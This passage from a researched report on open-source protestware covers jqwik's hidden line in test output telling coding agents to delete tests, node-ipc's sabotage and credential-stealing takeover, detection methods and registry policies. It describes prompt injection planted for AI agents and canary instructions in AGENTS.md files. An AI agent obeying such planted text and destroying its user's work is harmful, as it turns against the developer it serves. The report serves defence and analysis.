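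Snyk calls the new instruction non-destructive, which is true of files. An agent that followed it could still do harm by ignoring a failed test and continuing as if the code worked. That might be harder to spot than deleted tests, which show up when somebody reviews the agent's changes, because an ignored result may leave no trace in the code. But the new text does make the maintainer's wishes plain, so an agent could pass the message on to the user, who can then decide whether to keep using jqwik.

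The guide presents the message under the heading "Anti-AI Usage Clause", but the clause is best understood as a request. As several commenters on OSnews pointed out, jqwik's licence doesn't ban using the software with AI. The licence is the Eclipse Public License 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows use for any purpose. Link couldn't add a binding ban and still call the project open source in the usual sense, because the Open Source Initiative's definition rules out restrictions on fields of use.

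One commenter there replied that AI companies break the same licence when their models reproduce open-source code without the required notices. That may be a fair complaint about how companies train models, but it doesn't apply to a developer whose agent only runs jqwik's tests.

### Link's defence and the replies

In his post of 9 June, Link called the line "an act of self-defence" and said he had followed his own moral judgement. He said he never meant it to work as written. He wanted people who use coding agents to know that not everybody approves of what they do, and that there are good ethical reasons to object. He thought he had succeeded in this, "maybe a bit more than I intended".

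Link had already set out those reasons in November 2025. His essay *To Gen or Not to Gen*, which grew out of a magazine article written with a colleague, surveyed the ethical problems of generative AI. According to Ars Technica, his objections include energy use, electronic waste, misinformation, the treatment of other people's intellectual property, and damage to education and democracy. Link argued that people should weigh all of a technology's effects before using or recommending it.

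Someone can accept all these objections and still think the line was wrong. Batllet called it legitimate for a developer to keep AI agents away from a project, but objected to harming other people in protest. If an agent obeyed the line, Batllet wrote, the harm would fall on "the human operator downstream", since the agent has no interests of its own. The line is hard to justify as self-defence, because a developer who used jqwik with an agent was doing something the licence allowed, and might well have been another volunteer with no say in how AI companies behave. The developer whom Marak Squires had shut out of colors made a similar complaint in 2022.

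Link's claim that he never meant the instruction to work is plausible. The wording was crude, and when an agent reports the line to its user, as Claude Code did, the protest reaches the person it was meant for. But the protest would have reached users without a request to delete anything, as version 1.10.1 showed within days. A developer deciding whether to install a package can't rely on the maintainer privately hoping that agents will refuse the instruction.

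Critics also objected to the release erasing the message from the terminal output. In version 1.10.0's documentation, Link presented this as a courtesy that spared human readers an irrelevant line. HD Moore, a veteran open-source developer who runs the security company runZero, told reporters that he sympathised with some of Link's concerns about AI. But TechSpot quotes him as saying that the release "just seems mean", because it hid the message from people reading the terminal and put tests that users had written at risk. One commenter on Slashdot claimed that an agent that obeyed the message would at worst have deleted its local copy of the library. Moore's reading is more natural, since "jqwik tests" would ordinarily mean the tests that people write with jqwik.

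Link also had supporters. The OSnews writer argued that developers who let an AI system add other people's code without knowing what it does have only themselves to blame. This is partly right, because a developer who lets an agent delete files unsupervised is taking a risk with or without jqwik. But one could excuse node-ipc on the same grounds, since its users could have read its code too. Knowing what all the code does is also a lot to expect of people whose projects depend on hundreds of packages, most of which they didn't choose.

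A Slashdot commenter who regularly uses AI agents offered a more interesting defence. An agent that falls for such an obvious line might also hand passwords to a criminal, the commenter argued, so Link had done people a service by exposing the weakness. Another commenter replied with a story about someone who noticed strangers installing software from a personal Ubuntu repository. The owner added a package that changed the strangers' desktop wallpaper to a warning that their computers could have been taken over. The warning made the danger clear without putting anyone's work at risk, and Batllet had suggested that Link do something similar.

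Two people on Slashdot debated who would have been to blame if an agent had deleted someone's tests. One compared the developer using the agent to someone who lets a dog loose in a kindergarten and is responsible if it bites a child. The other replied that the author of a hidden instruction is more like someone who trains a dangerous dog and then releases it there. The two views are compatible, since a developer should limit what an agent can do and a maintainer shouldn't ask it to destroy the developer's work. The legal position is less clear, because jqwik's licence disclaims any warranty only as far as the law allows, and laws differ on whether such a disclaimer covers intentional harm.

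Batllet's project stopped using jqwik because the release didn't fit "our trust requirements for build-time dependencies", according to the explanation reproduced on OSnews. Batllet gave several reasons, including the destructive instruction and its concealment, but the underlying worry was that the maintainer had been willing to publish it. A milder message in the next version doesn't remove that worry, because Link can still publish whatever he likes. Link told Ars Technica that he was receiving threats "from many sides" and would say nothing more until he had consulted a lawyer.

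### Instructions that expose unreviewed contributions

Other maintainers have planted instructions for agents with the narrower aim of identifying contributions that a coding agent wrote and nobody checked. Such a contribution may take two minutes to submit but can leave a project with code to maintain for years. *Open source set a trap in the file the agent obeys* (Churchill, 2026) describes two examples from Linux projects. Both use AGENTS.md, a file that tells coding agents how to work on a project's code.

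NetworkManager, which handles network connections on Linux computers, asks agents to include the word "biblioklept" in any commit message, change description or review reply they write. The word means a book thief and is very unlikely to come up in a discussion of networking software. An automatic check searches submissions for it. systemd, which starts and manages services on many Linux systems, tells agents to put a note at the top of its README whenever they change the source code. The note asks the contributor to remove it by hand to confirm that they have reviewed the work. If the note is still there when the change is submitted, the maintainers can infer that nobody reviewed it.

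These maintainers put their requests in a file meant for instructing agents, and the requests apply only to work submitted to their own projects. Link put his instruction in test output, where developers expect results, and it reached people who were using jqwik to test their own software. An agent that followed his instruction could also have destroyed its user's tests, while one that follows systemd's rule only adds a line that its user can quickly delete.

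Neither method is a reliable detector. Someone can delete "biblioklept" without reading the rest of the change, and an agent might ignore the request or point it out to its user. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a contributor may have reviewed the code carefully but missed one strange word in the description. systemd's version is fairer in this respect because it checks for the review itself and doesn't penalise anyone for using an agent.

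Churchill observes that both methods work because agents follow the instructions file, and that this also makes the file dangerous. When an agent works on a project its user didn't write, the instructions come from strangers. The agent has good reason to follow instructions about code style or how to label a contribution, but much less reason to follow one that would delete the user's files or send them elsewhere, even if it appears in the same file.

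## How sabotage is detected, and how long it takes

jqwik 1.10.0 had been on Maven Central for two days when Ramon Batllet reported its hidden line, although build systems that ran it had been storing the evidence in their logs all along. How soon somebody notices sabotage depends on what they examine. A reviewer or a scanner can inspect a release before it runs, a test can watch it run, and users can find out the hard way.

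### Users whose programs break

A user whose program breaks sees a symptom, such as a terminal full of garbled characters, and has to find out which of several hundred packages caused it. GitHub's *"Zalgo" bomb from dependency on the "colors" package* (2022) is an example of a report that a developer filed with another project on 9 January. It was first titled as a malware report, which left open whether the fault lay in that project's own package or one of its dependencies. The problem was then traced to colors 1.4.1, which was already under discussion, and a developer on the project changed the code the same day.

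Vue CLI's users noticed just as quickly. Krebs on Security quotes a sarcastic comment about politics in software, posted on 15 March 2022, the day node-ipc 9.2.2 came out and began leaving text files on people's desktops.

Users mostly catch the sabotage that everyone can see, and only after it has harmed someone. With colors, the harm was usually a broken build, but the first user to discover node-ipc's file-overwriting code this way would have lost files.

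People usually report such problems on the package's own GitHub page, which the maintainer controls. According to Checkmarx, Brandon Nozaki Miller repeatedly edited the title and description of the main complaint about node-ipc. GitHub kept the earlier wording in the edit history, but someone skimming the list of open issues would have seen Miller's version.

### People who read the change

A reviewer can compare a new release with the previous one and ask what each new line is for. This would have exposed most of the sabotage described so far. The loop in colors was undisguised in the package's main file, and jqwik's change was seven lines long, in a function whose name revealed its purpose. Miller's code added 68 lines to a node-ipc file of more than 1,000. He had encoded the telltale words, but Snyk considered the encoded text and the requests to an outside web address enough to raise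 an alarm.

Comparing two releases only works if somebody has checked the older one. A reviewer who compared node-ipc 10.1.2 with 10.1.1 would have seen only a new version number, because both contained the destructive code. In 9.2.2, the code that wrote to the desktop was in a new dependency, peacenotwar, so a reviewer who read only node-ipc's own files would have seen that the dependency was added but not what it did.

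Few projects could review everything they install. He et al. found a median of 150 transitive dependencies per project. Spending ten minutes on one release of each would take 25 hours. Reviewers also need to read the package from the registry, since it may differ from the source code on GitHub.

### Scanners that look for suspicious features

A scanner is a program that searches a package's files for features common in malicious code, such as install scripts, new network connections, code that writes files, or obfuscation (rewriting code to make it hard to read). It reports what it finds, sometimes with a score, and someone then has to decide whether those features are harmful.

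The table shows which of these features each release added. The last row is the account takeover of May 2026.

| Release | Install script | Network connection | Writes files | Obfuscated or encoded text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| faker 6.6.6 | No | No | No | No |
| colors 1.4.1 | No | No | No | No |
| es5-ext (March 2022) | Yes | No | No | No |
| node-ipc 10.1.1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| node-ipc 9.2.2 | No | No | Yes, through peacenotwar | No |
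| jqwik 1.10.0 | No | No | No | No |
| node-ipc 9.1.6, 9.2.3 and 12.0.1 (2026) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A scanner that looked only for install scripts would have caught es5-ext, whose script printed an appeal for peace, and missed every release that did damage. Three of the releases have none of the four features. Endless loops and printed sentences use the same programming constructs as ordinary code, and faker's release had no code to scan. A rule flagging packages that suddenly lose most of their contents might have caught it.

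An alarm about a maintainer has to reach the registry or the package's users, because the maintainer can dismiss it. In 2022 Checkmarx ran ChainAlert, a free service that warned maintainers of signs of account takeover. It detected abnormal activity in node-ipc and opened an issue on the project's GitHub page. Miller, who had caused the activity, closed the issue. Checkmarx later said it planned to add detection of self-sabotage.

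### The takeover of node-ipc in May 2026

Scanners do much better against credential theft, as node-ipc's second incident shows. On 14 May 2026, eleven days before Johannes Link released jqwik 1.10.0, somebody published three malicious versions of node-ipc in 55 seconds. *node-ipc Compromised* (Carta, 2026) gives the registry times as 14:25:30 UTC for 12.0.1, 14:26:01 for 9.2.3 and 14:26:25 for 9.1.6. The package had 822,257 downloads in the preceding week, according to SafeDep's *Compromised node-ipc on npm*.

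The publisher chose version numbers that projects would install automatically. npm listed 12.0.1 as the latest version, so anyone who installed node-ipc without naming a version got it. A project with the caret range ^9.1.1 would have received 9.2.3, and one restricted to bug fixes for 9.1 would have received 9.1.6. Carta says ranges on versions 10 and 11 would also have picked up a malicious release, but that appears to be a mistake, because a caret range doesn't cross major versions.

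The releases came from the account of a secondary maintainer, one of twelve people allowed to publish node-ipc. The account had never published it before, and had not published any package since 29 April 2022. Its contact email address used the domain of a software company that seems to no longer exist. The domain's registration had lapsed, and on 10 March 2026 someone registered it again and set it up to receive email.

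Whoever owns a domain can receive email sent to its addresses, including password reset links. Carta therefore thinks the new owner requested a reset from npm and took over the account, but calls this a working hypothesis. Snyk is similarly cautious in *Malicious node-ipc versions published to npm in suspected maintainer account compromise* (2026), which cites reports that put the new registration on 7 May. Either registration date would fit this explanation. SafeDep also argues against a maintainer gone rogue, because publishing identical code in three releases within a minute suggests automation, and the code looked nothing like the account holder's earlier work.

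Each release contained the same 80 kilobytes of obfuscated code at the end of one of node-ipc's main files. Datadog Security Labs' *Backdoored node-ipc npm releases steal developer credentials through DNS queries* (2026) notes that the code ran when a program loaded the package, not through an install script, while node-ipc went on working normally. The code collected passwords and access keys from more than a hundred kinds of file, including the settings of AI coding tools such as Claude Code. It sent them out as DNS queries, the lookups that turn website names into numerical addresses. Many firewalls let these queries through without inspection. A machine where a coding agent works is likely to hold several of the files the code looked for.

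None of this code was in node-ipc's public source, so a review of the source would not have found it. Wiz concludes that the attacker uploaded it straight to npm, and the last change on GitHub was in August 2024. Comparing the package with its source is therefore a good way to detect this sort of takeover, but it would not have caught the sabotage in colors or jqwik, whose maintainers put it in the public source themselves. The comparison also takes some work, because a build program normally generates the affected file.

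Socket's *Popular node-ipc npm Package Infected with Credential Stealer* (2026) reports that the company's AI scanner classified the releases as malware about three minutes after publication. Independent researchers analysed the code publicly on node-ipc's GitHub page, and one of them reported it to npm within the first hour. Semgrep's *Not Your IPC, but node-ipc* (2026) estimates that the versions were available for about two hours, which would mean npm removed them between one and two hours after that report. OSV published its database entry for the takeover, *MAL-2026-3744* (2026), at 16:53 UTC, nearly two and a half hours after the first release.

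One warning came before there was any malicious code to find. On 29 April, Depi, a tool made by Carta's company, flagged the maintainer's account because of the lapsed domain and advised its users to avoid versions that account could publish. An agent could also use this check, which works because an abandoned account shows outward signs of weakness. It would have found nothing wrong with Miller or Link, who were active maintainers using their own accounts.

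### False alarms

The three-minute figure comes from Socket, which sells the scanner, and doesn't measure how many harmless releases the scanner flags. Malicious releases are rare, so false alerts can outnumber real ones even when the scanner wrongly flags only a small share of harmless releases. Suppose a registry receives 10,000 releases in a day and ten of them are malicious. A scanner that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce about 109 alerts, of which only nine are real. If it wrongly flags 0.1%, it will produce about 19 alerts, nearly half of them real.

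Somebody has to check those alerts unless the scanner is allowed to block releases by itself. Blocking a new release for an hour does little harm unless the release fixes an urgent security flaw. Deleting an old one by mistake could break thousands of projects, as the withdrawal of left-pad did in 2016. A registry therefore has reason to demand more evidence than a developer who can stay on last week's version does.

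Experts can also mistake an ordinary feature for a suspicious one. Socket's analysis of the takeover lists the date on every file in the three packages, 26 October 1985, as a warning sign. But npm's own packaging code puts that date on the files of ordinary packages, so a scanner that relied on it would flag many harmless releases.

People may disagree about what counts as a false alarm for protestware. Socket classified seven versions of node-ipc as malicious: the three from 2026, the two that overwrote files, and two that brought in peacenotwar and only left a note on the desktop. Blocking all seven is a sensible default, but someone who sees only the label "malicious" can't tell whether to delete a text file or replace every password on the machine.

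### Running the package in a sandbox

Testers can also run the release in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the files, network and credentials a program can reach. They install and load the package, perhaps call some of its functions, and record the files it touches and the connections it attempts. Obfuscation hinders this method less than it hinders a scanner, because even obfuscated code must eventually act.

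A sandbox would have caught the sabotage in the colors package within seconds. It would also have recorded jqwik's line, but a monitor that tracks only files and connections would have missed it. sweetalert2 waited three days before freezing the page, which is longer than most tests are likely to run.

node-ipc 10.1.1 is the case where the chances can be calculated, because NVD published the code. Each time a program loaded the package, the code drew a random number between 0 and 4, rounded it to the nearest whole number and carried on only if the result was 0 or 1. The five possible results are not equally likely:

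- Numbers below 0.5 round to 0, which covers one eighth of the range.
- Numbers from 0.5 up to 1.5 round to 1, which covers a quarter of the range.
- All the others round to 2, 3 or 4, and the code stops.

The chance of carrying on was therefore 1/8 + 1/4 = 3/8, or 37.5%. Some advisories give a lower figure, such as the 25% in *Tyler Resch*, a page in dbugs' vulnerability catalogue.

Suppose a tester in Moscow ran the program five times and looked for overwritten files. Each run had a 5/8 chance of overwriting nothing, so the chance of finding nothing in all five was (5/8)⁵, or about 10%. The tester would have needed seven runs to bring that below 5%. A tester who believed the 25% figure would have planned on eleven. The code overwrote files only if the machine's connection appeared to come from Russia or Belarus, so a tester whose connection appeared to come from anywhere else would have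 found nothing in any number of runs.

A tester who monitored network traffic would have done better. The code drew its random number before it looked up the computer's location, so three runs in eight contacted the lookup service, wherever the computer was. Five runs in Ohio would have had about a 90% chance of revealing at least one such request, and a package for passing messages between programs has no obvious reason to look up a computer's country. But a sandbox that cut off the network without recording attempted connections would have missed the request and also prevented the code from determining the country. The code also waited up to a second before drawing the number, so a test that shut the program down sooner could have missed everything.

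JavaScript has two systems for loading packages. According to Socket, only the file for the older system contained the theft code in the 2026 package, so a test that used the newer system would normally have loaded a clean file. The analyses disagree about a check on a file name. Carta writes that the code became active only if the name of the main program matched a stored fingerprint, in which case a tester running their own small script would probably have seen nothing. Socket found that the check affected only what the package returned to the program, and that the theft happened either way. Socket's account is more detailed, but its sandbox test doesn't settle the disagreement, because the researchers set a switch that made the code go directly to the theft.

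### Language models that read code

A language model can read a release's code, its documentation and the changes since the last version, then describe what the release does. Unlike a scanner with fixed rules, it can compare the code with the package's purpose. A library that prints coloured text shouldn't loop forever when it loads, and a testing library shouldn't contain instructions to delete tests. A capable model that read the changes in colors 1.4.1 and jqwik 1.10.0 would probably have flagged both releases, though neither had any of the features in the scanner table.

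The public evidence for this is still thin. Claude Code recognised jqwik's line, but only in test output after the package had run, which would have been too late if the release had overwritten files. Socket's scanner examined the node-ipc takeover before most people could have installed it, but that release contained heavily obfuscated theft code, which is much easier for a scanner to detect than a single printed sentence.

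A fluent explanation can also be wrong. OSV's entry for the 2026 takeover includes a description from Amazon Inspector, a security scanning service, which attributes version 9.2.3 to the maintainer and calls it protestware. It describes a check of the computer's location and overwritten files, which is what happened in 2022. A few lines earlier, the same entry correctly reports a compromised account and stolen credentials. Whoever or whatever wrote the Amazon text seems to have recognised the package's name and assumed the details were the same as before. A user who believed that text might have looked for damaged files and left the stolen credentials in use.

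A package can contain text meant to influence a model reviewing it, so a model's approval should count for less than a specific objection that somebody can check.

### Time to the first public report

The dates of first reports are less exact than they look. Fan and colleagues count the days from when the maintainer added the protest to the source code to the first issue they identified on the package's GitHub page. They get two days for colors (8 to 10 January 2022) and seven for es5-ext (8 to 15 March 2022). But the downstream report about colors and Ben Josef's public warning both date from 9 January, so two days is too long. The es5-ext figure may also be too long. Its maintainer opened an issue to collect the discussion, and if the study counts that issue, somebody may have noticed the message earlier.

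For node-ipc 10.1.1, the first report is harder to date. Snyk suspects that Miller removed the destructive code on 8 March because of a complaint on GitHub, which would put the discovery within a day of the release. But in that discussion Miller described the code as part of a new major version, and he released version 11 only after the removal, so the complaint may have come later. It came no later than 16 March, when Snyk published its account.

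| Release | Published | First public report | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| colors, first bad version | 8 January 2022 | 9 January (10 January in the study) | One to two days |
| es5-ext | 8 March 2022 | 15 March or earlier | Up to seven days |
| node-ipc 10.1.1 | 7 March 2022 | Between 8 and 16 March | Up to nine days |
| node-ipc 9.2.2 | 15 March 2022 | 15 March | Hours |
| jqwik 1.10.0 | 25 May 2026 | 27 May | Two days |
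| node-ipc takeover | 14 May 2026 | 14 May | Under an hour |

If the es5-ext protest did take a week to detect, it was probably because its message appeared only in Russian time zones and nothing stopped working. Fan and colleagues found no developers discussing it within the first day and 37 within a week. For colors, they found nine within the first day and 136 within a week.

jqwik is a fairer comparison for the takeover than the 2022 cases because it came out in the same month, and automated monitoring of npm may have improved a good deal in the four years since 2022. jqwik still took two days to detect. Java packages may get less scrutiny than npm packages, but the table of features suggests a simpler reason, which is that the takeover code did several things scanners look for and jqwik's code did none of them.

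Many tools only check whether a package has an advisory, a public record of the affected versions and what is wrong with them. They detect sabotage later than tools that examine the package itself, because someone has to publish the advisory first. The GitHub Advisory Database had an entry for colors on 10 January 2022, but OSV's *Embedded Malicious Code in node-ipc* (2022) dates the advisory for the file-overwriting code to late on 16 March, nine days after Miller published the code. A developer or agent that installed node-ipc 10.1.1 on 8 March and checked it against the database would have found no warning.

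## How registries and dependent projects respond

People can keep installing a sabotaged release after it has been found unless someone acts, and no single person or organisation can do everything needed to stop it. A registry can stop supplying the release but can't recall the copies people already have. If one project refuses the release, other projects may still accept it.

| Response | Who can do it | What it doesn't fix |
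|---|---|---|
| Remove a version | The registry; sometimes the maintainer | Copies already on people's machines |
| Make an earlier version the default again | The maintainer or the registry | Projects that ask for the bad version by number |
| Suspend the maintainer's account | The registry or the site that hosts the source code | Releases already on the registry |
| Publish an advisory | GitHub, other vulnerability databases, security companies | Projects that never check advisories |
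| Fork the package | Anyone, under an open-source licence | Projects that still use the old name |
| Pin an earlier version | Each dependent project | Flaws that turn up later in that version |
| Drop the package | Each dependent project | Other dependencies that bring it back in |

### Taking a release down

npm removed the two versions of node-ipc that overwrote files, 10.1.1 and 10.1.2, as Kula and Treude record. GitHub's listing, CVE-2022-23812, covers the same two versions. Later versions that brought in peacenotwar stayed available.

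This made the usual advice risky. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting node-ipc package* (2022) recommends upgrading to 10.1.3 or higher, a range that includes 11.0.0 and therefore peacenotwar. Snyk warns about this in a note, but a tool that only compares version numbers would miss the warning. The note also leaves out 9.2.2, the version Vue CLI users had received the day before.

Registries are reluctant to remove releases because other people's projects depend on them. npm never lets anyone change a published version or reuse its number. Maintainers can delete a new package within 72 hours only if no other package on npm depends on it. After that, the package must also have a single maintainer and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. Under these rules, Azer Koçulu could not have deleted left-pad, and Marak Squires could not have deleted colors. But the rules don't limit what a maintainer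 puts in the next version. They also prevent a maintainer who regrets a release of a popular package from deleting it without npm's help. The maintainer can still publish a better version or attach a warning to the bad one, which npm calls deprecating it.

PyPI gave maintainers much more freedom, letting them delete anything they had published. *PEP 763* (Woodruff and Challande, 2024) proposed a 72-hour limit there too. In July 2022 the maintainer of atomicwrites had deleted the project to get rid of its "critical" label, without realising that this would also delete every old release. The deletion broke other projects, including the testing tool pytest, until PyPI's administrators restored atomicwrites with the maintainer's consent. Woodruff and Challande also point out that deletion destroys evidence, which makes it harder to tell a well-meaning maintainer from an attacker covering their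 tracks. The proposal was withdrawn in September 2025 on procedural grounds, because a formal Python proposal turned out not to be the obvious place to set PyPI's policy.

Maven Central is the strictest of the three. Sonatype, which runs it, says in *Can I change, modify, delete, remove, or update a component on Central?* that publishers can do none of these things. It gives the example of a product that works around a bug in version 1.3 of a mathematics library. If somebody repaired version 1.3 itself, the workaround would start producing errors. In *Immutability of Published Components*, Sonatype promises to supply every dependency exactly as its publisher released it, which preserves bad releases along with good ones.

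In 2019, while removing some disputed components after a legal notice from the search company Elasticsearch, Sonatype wrote that it would consider removing components only for infringement of intellectual property or "clearly malicious code". Sonatype at first refused to remove jqwik-engine 1.10.0, which contained Johannes Link's line, but later agreed. The 2019 rule could support either decision, because the component did no damage itself but printed a request for someone else to do it.

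Removing a release may not protect people who have already downloaded it. Java build tools download each version once and then reuse the local copy without checking Maven Central for changes. A computer that had already run jqwik 1.10.0 could keep running it.

Sonatype has drafted another remedy, the *Central Approved Remediation for Emergencies (CARE) Policy*, which would let approved outsiders publish a fix under a package's existing name, with a version number such as 1.2.3.1-care. The policy is mainly for cases where the maintainer is absent or too slow. It might also cover a maintainer who refuses to help, because Sonatype could approve a fix without the maintainer's agreement as a last resort. The old release would remain available, though, and a project would receive the fix only if its own files or build tools selected it.

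### Banning a maintainer and replacing a package

GitHub also acted against Squires himself. Fan and colleagues write that it banned his action and his faker repository. One developer they quote complained that GitHub had removed Squires's code along with him. The ban can't have erased everything permanently, because the researchers still collected discussions of his colors package from GitHub in 2023.

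Suspending an account is a blunt response. When GitHub suspended some Russian developers' accounts during the war in Ukraine, their pull requests, bug reports and comments vanished from other people's projects. Kula and Treude quote a lead maintainer of Quick and Nimble, two projects for Apple developers, who noticed the gaps while writing release notes. GitHub later restored the missing material. If GitHub had treated Squires the same way, the thread he opened about colors would have disappeared while users were still discussing the problem there. Suspending a GitHub account also leaves the package on npm, because maintainers publish to the two services separately.

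A fork avoids dealing with the maintainer. Squires had invited others to fork faker, and developers from several companies took it over as a community project. They published an update on 14 January 2022, about ten days after he emptied the original. But the name faker on npm still leads to the empty release, so every project that wanted the working code had to change its own files.

npm had described this kind of outcome in 2016, using an invented package called superfoo. Its exhausted owner wants it gone. npm keeps it available with a warning, and a consultancy that relies on it publishes its own copy as coolfoo. This works well for a consultancy that notices the warning.

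### The written rules on protest code

npm's terms ban malicious code and anything "illegal, offensive, or otherwise harmful". They also ban packages that display advertisements when somebody installs or runs them, but they have no rule about political messages. An install script that advertised a product would therefore break a specific rule, while es5-ext's appeal for peace did not. npm keeps a good deal of discretion, however, and may remove content without notice if it suspects a violation.

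GitHub, npm's owner, forbids using its platform to support unlawful attacks that cause "technical harms", which include downtime, excessive use of resources and loss of data. The loop in colors caused downtime and node-ipc destroyed data, so both caused technical harms. It is less clear whether a maintainer's sabotage of his own package is an unlawful attack, and the answer may depend on the country.

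npm can now stop a release before anyone installs it. In GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), the company announced on 28 July that npm would scan every new release and then publish it, hold it for a person to review, or block it. This usually takes about five minutes, and a publisher whose package npm blocks may be able to appeal. Publishers of security tools that resemble malware must declare them, but a protester can't make destructive code acceptable with such a declaration. npm still prohibits code that exists primarily to cause harm.

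PyPI's *Acceptable Use Policy* fits protestware well. It forbids significantly harming other users, and PyPI resolves disputes in favour of users as a whole. PyPI's main emergency measure, described in *Project Quarantine* (2024), fits less well. Administrators can hide a suspicious project from installers and stop its owner from changing it while they investigate, and they can later reverse the decision. Between August and December 2024, they quarantined about 140 projects and cleared only one, whose owner had corrected a breach of the rule against obfuscated code.

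A quarantine covers the whole project because most malware reports on PyPI concern projects that are entirely malicious. The administrators knew that an established project might have a single bad release, and they accepted the risk of disrupting people who used its older versions. Protestware usually arrives as a bad release of an established project. If colors had been on PyPI, a quarantine would have blocked the good version 1.4.0 along with the looping ones. PyPI also lets maintainers "yank" a single release, which discourages new installs but doesn't prevent them.

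The most explicit rule on protestware comes from a database of reports on malicious packages run by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2023). To count as malicious, a package must either damage confidentiality, availability or integrity enough that someone would have to respond to an incident, or send out an identifier, such as a username, that an attacker could use directly in a further attack. In practice, such damage means exposing secrets, stopping a system from working or altering data. The package must also break the registry's terms or reasonably deserve removal. Protestware that affects none of those three properties, such as OpenSSF's example of a message logged to a console, isn't malicious, but protestware that destroys files or slows a system down may be.

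| | Can a maintainer delete a release? | What the operator can do | Rule most relevant to protest code |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | Rarely, if other packages depend on it | Hold, block or remove it; suspend the account | Bans on malicious and harmful content |
| PyPI | Yes, as of 2024 | Quarantine or remove the project | Ban on significantly harming other users |
| Maven Central | No | Remove it in exceptional cases | Exception for clearly malicious code |
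| OpenSSF database | Not applicable | List the package; withdraw a mistaken report | Malicious only if it harms the system |

OpenSSF's test works for most of the 2022 cases. It would include node-ipc 10.1.1 and almost certainly the looping versions of colors, and it would leave out es5-ext. jqwik 1.10.0 is harder to classify. It only printed a message to the console, like OpenSSF's example of harmless protestware, but an agent that obeyed the message would have deleted the user's tests. OpenSSF wrote that example at least a year before jqwik 1.10.0 was released, when the expected reader of a console message was a person.

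### What dependent projects did

Fan and colleagues tried to measure how many projects dropped a package after its maintainer's protest. They followed links from GitHub discussions of the colors package to other repositories and found 146 JavaScript projects that listed colors in package.json. They tracked changes to that entry after the sabotage. For comparison, they did the same with ua-parser-js, which an outsider had hijacked through its maintainer's account in October 2021.

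| Change to the dependency | colors (146 repositories) | ua-parser-js (18 repositories) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 6% |
| Removed | 15% | 6% |
| Upgraded | 7% | 82% |
| Downgraded | 0.5% | None |
| Added | 0.5% | 6% |

The researchers' two papers conflict on these results. *Going Viral*, a two-page summary by Fan, Wang and colleagues (2024), reports that 15% of the repositories abandoned colors and 82% abandoned ua-parser-js. In the full paper, 82% upgraded ua-parser-js and only 6% removed it. The full paper is more convincing, because developers could upgrade the hijacked package to a clean newer version. Those who did still relied on the package, so they had not abandoned it.

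The papers also describe the 146 repositories differently, as ones that "discussed" the colors issue in the summary and as ones that "depend on" colors in the full paper. Both descriptions are partly right, because the researchers found the repositories through discussions and then selected those that listed the package. The repositories are therefore not a random sample of the more than 19,000 projects that depended on colors, and they were probably more likely to act than the rest because someone had mentioned the problem there.

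The corrected comparison suggests that developers were more willing to drop a package after a protest (15%) than after a hijacking (6%). But the 6% is one repository out of 18, and one more removal would have doubled it, so the study can't settle the question.

Some of the 77% of projects counted as "no change" may have been protected from the endless loop without editing package.json. A project that already specified version 1.4.0 exactly had nothing to change. A lockfile could protect others. When a registry removes a bad release, a range such as ^1.4.0 leads back to the last good version at the next fresh install. The "added" row is also misleading. Netlify's developers responded to the sabotage by adding colors to their own package.json at 1.4.0, which this table would count as adopting the package.

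Developers also helped one another. Fan and colleagues classified 35% of the 684 posts about colors and es5-ext as technical instructions for dealing with the protest. That figure seems high, because the category includes posts about the licence and one from someone who couldn't start a program and asked how to force npm to use an older version. Only 100 posts, about 15%, recommended changing the version or using a different package. All of these were about colors, which is understandable, since es5-ext kept working.

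Reactions to jqwik followed the same pattern on a much smaller scale. Ramon Batllet dropped the library. *protestware for coding agents* (2026) reports that a co-maintainer of pgjdbc, which connects Java programs to PostgreSQL databases, said he would look for a similar testing tool elsewhere. Developers can replace a testing library if they have time to rewrite some tests, but it is much harder to drop a package that arrives through four others.

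### Where protest becomes malware

Squires's defenders point out that he had promised nothing. He gave colors away under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use the code and offers no warranty. He had complained publicly about unpaid work, and the older versions still existed. Projects received the bad release because they accepted new versions without checking them. One commenter quoted by Fan and colleagues wrote that people who suffered serious disruption had "brought it on themselves with their bad dev practices". It is also fair to ask why a volunteer should owe a working update to a large company that can use his work without owing him anything.

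There is also a good case for letting maintainers speak. The Open Source Initiative regards protest as a form of free speech that deserves protection. But in the statement quoted by Kula and Treude, it argues that vandalising projects does more harm than good, and it tells maintainers to use their power "wisely".

Opponents of sabotage can accept that a volunteer may stop working whenever they like, ask for money or put a political statement in the documentation. Publishing a release that is meant to fail is different because it uses other people's trust in routine updates to run code they would have refused. Disclaiming a warranty doesn't give the author permission to break things deliberately. Some of the code may also belong to other contributors. One developer wrote that colors was "their code, not his".

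Brandon Nozaki Miller defended his actions by saying that everything was "public, documented, licensed and open source". This defence is reasonable for peacenotwar but weak for the code that overwrote files, which he had disguised and left undocumented.

Critics of node-ipc also objected that it singled out people in Russia and Belarus. Kula and Treude cite the rule that an open-source licence must not discriminate against any person or group. But that rule covers the terms of a licence, and a program with a neutral licence can still destroy files in one country. The stronger objection to node-ipc is the moral one that it harmed people because of where they were. The licence rule applies more directly to the modules for Amazon's cloud services, whose maintainer added terms for users from Russia and Belarus. Under those terms, using the code meant agreeing that Russia had illegally annexed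 Crimea.

Cheong and colleagues imagine a maintainer, Violet, who changes her library so that it won't work in certain regions. Following Kant, they ask whether she could accept a world in which every programmer did the same. They doubt it, since one of those programmers might disable life-support machines in a hospital. A notice expressing solidarity is easier to defend by this test, and if every programmer added one, the notices might even help the cause.

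They also try to weigh the consequences, which is harder. Other developers might undo a harmless protest in an hour, while destructive code could take far longer to repair. But nobody knows how to measure a protest's political good or weigh it against a small risk of a death, so the result depends largely on the initial estimates.

Both approaches distinguish a notice from a wiped disk, but few people would confuse those anyway. For the disputed cases in between, it helps to ask whether the protest would still have worked if nobody's software had failed. The message in es5-ext would have, but the protest in colors depended on breaking other people's programs, so it fails this test even though the damage was easy to reverse. The protest in jqwik 1.10.0 could work without any agent obeying it, but it still included an instruction to do damage.

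People harmed by protestware may have little hope of compensation. Cheong and colleagues note that protestware crosses borders, which leaves its legal status unclear. npm holds publishers solely responsible for what they upload and, as far as the law allows, limits its own liability to $50.

### What reaches a machine

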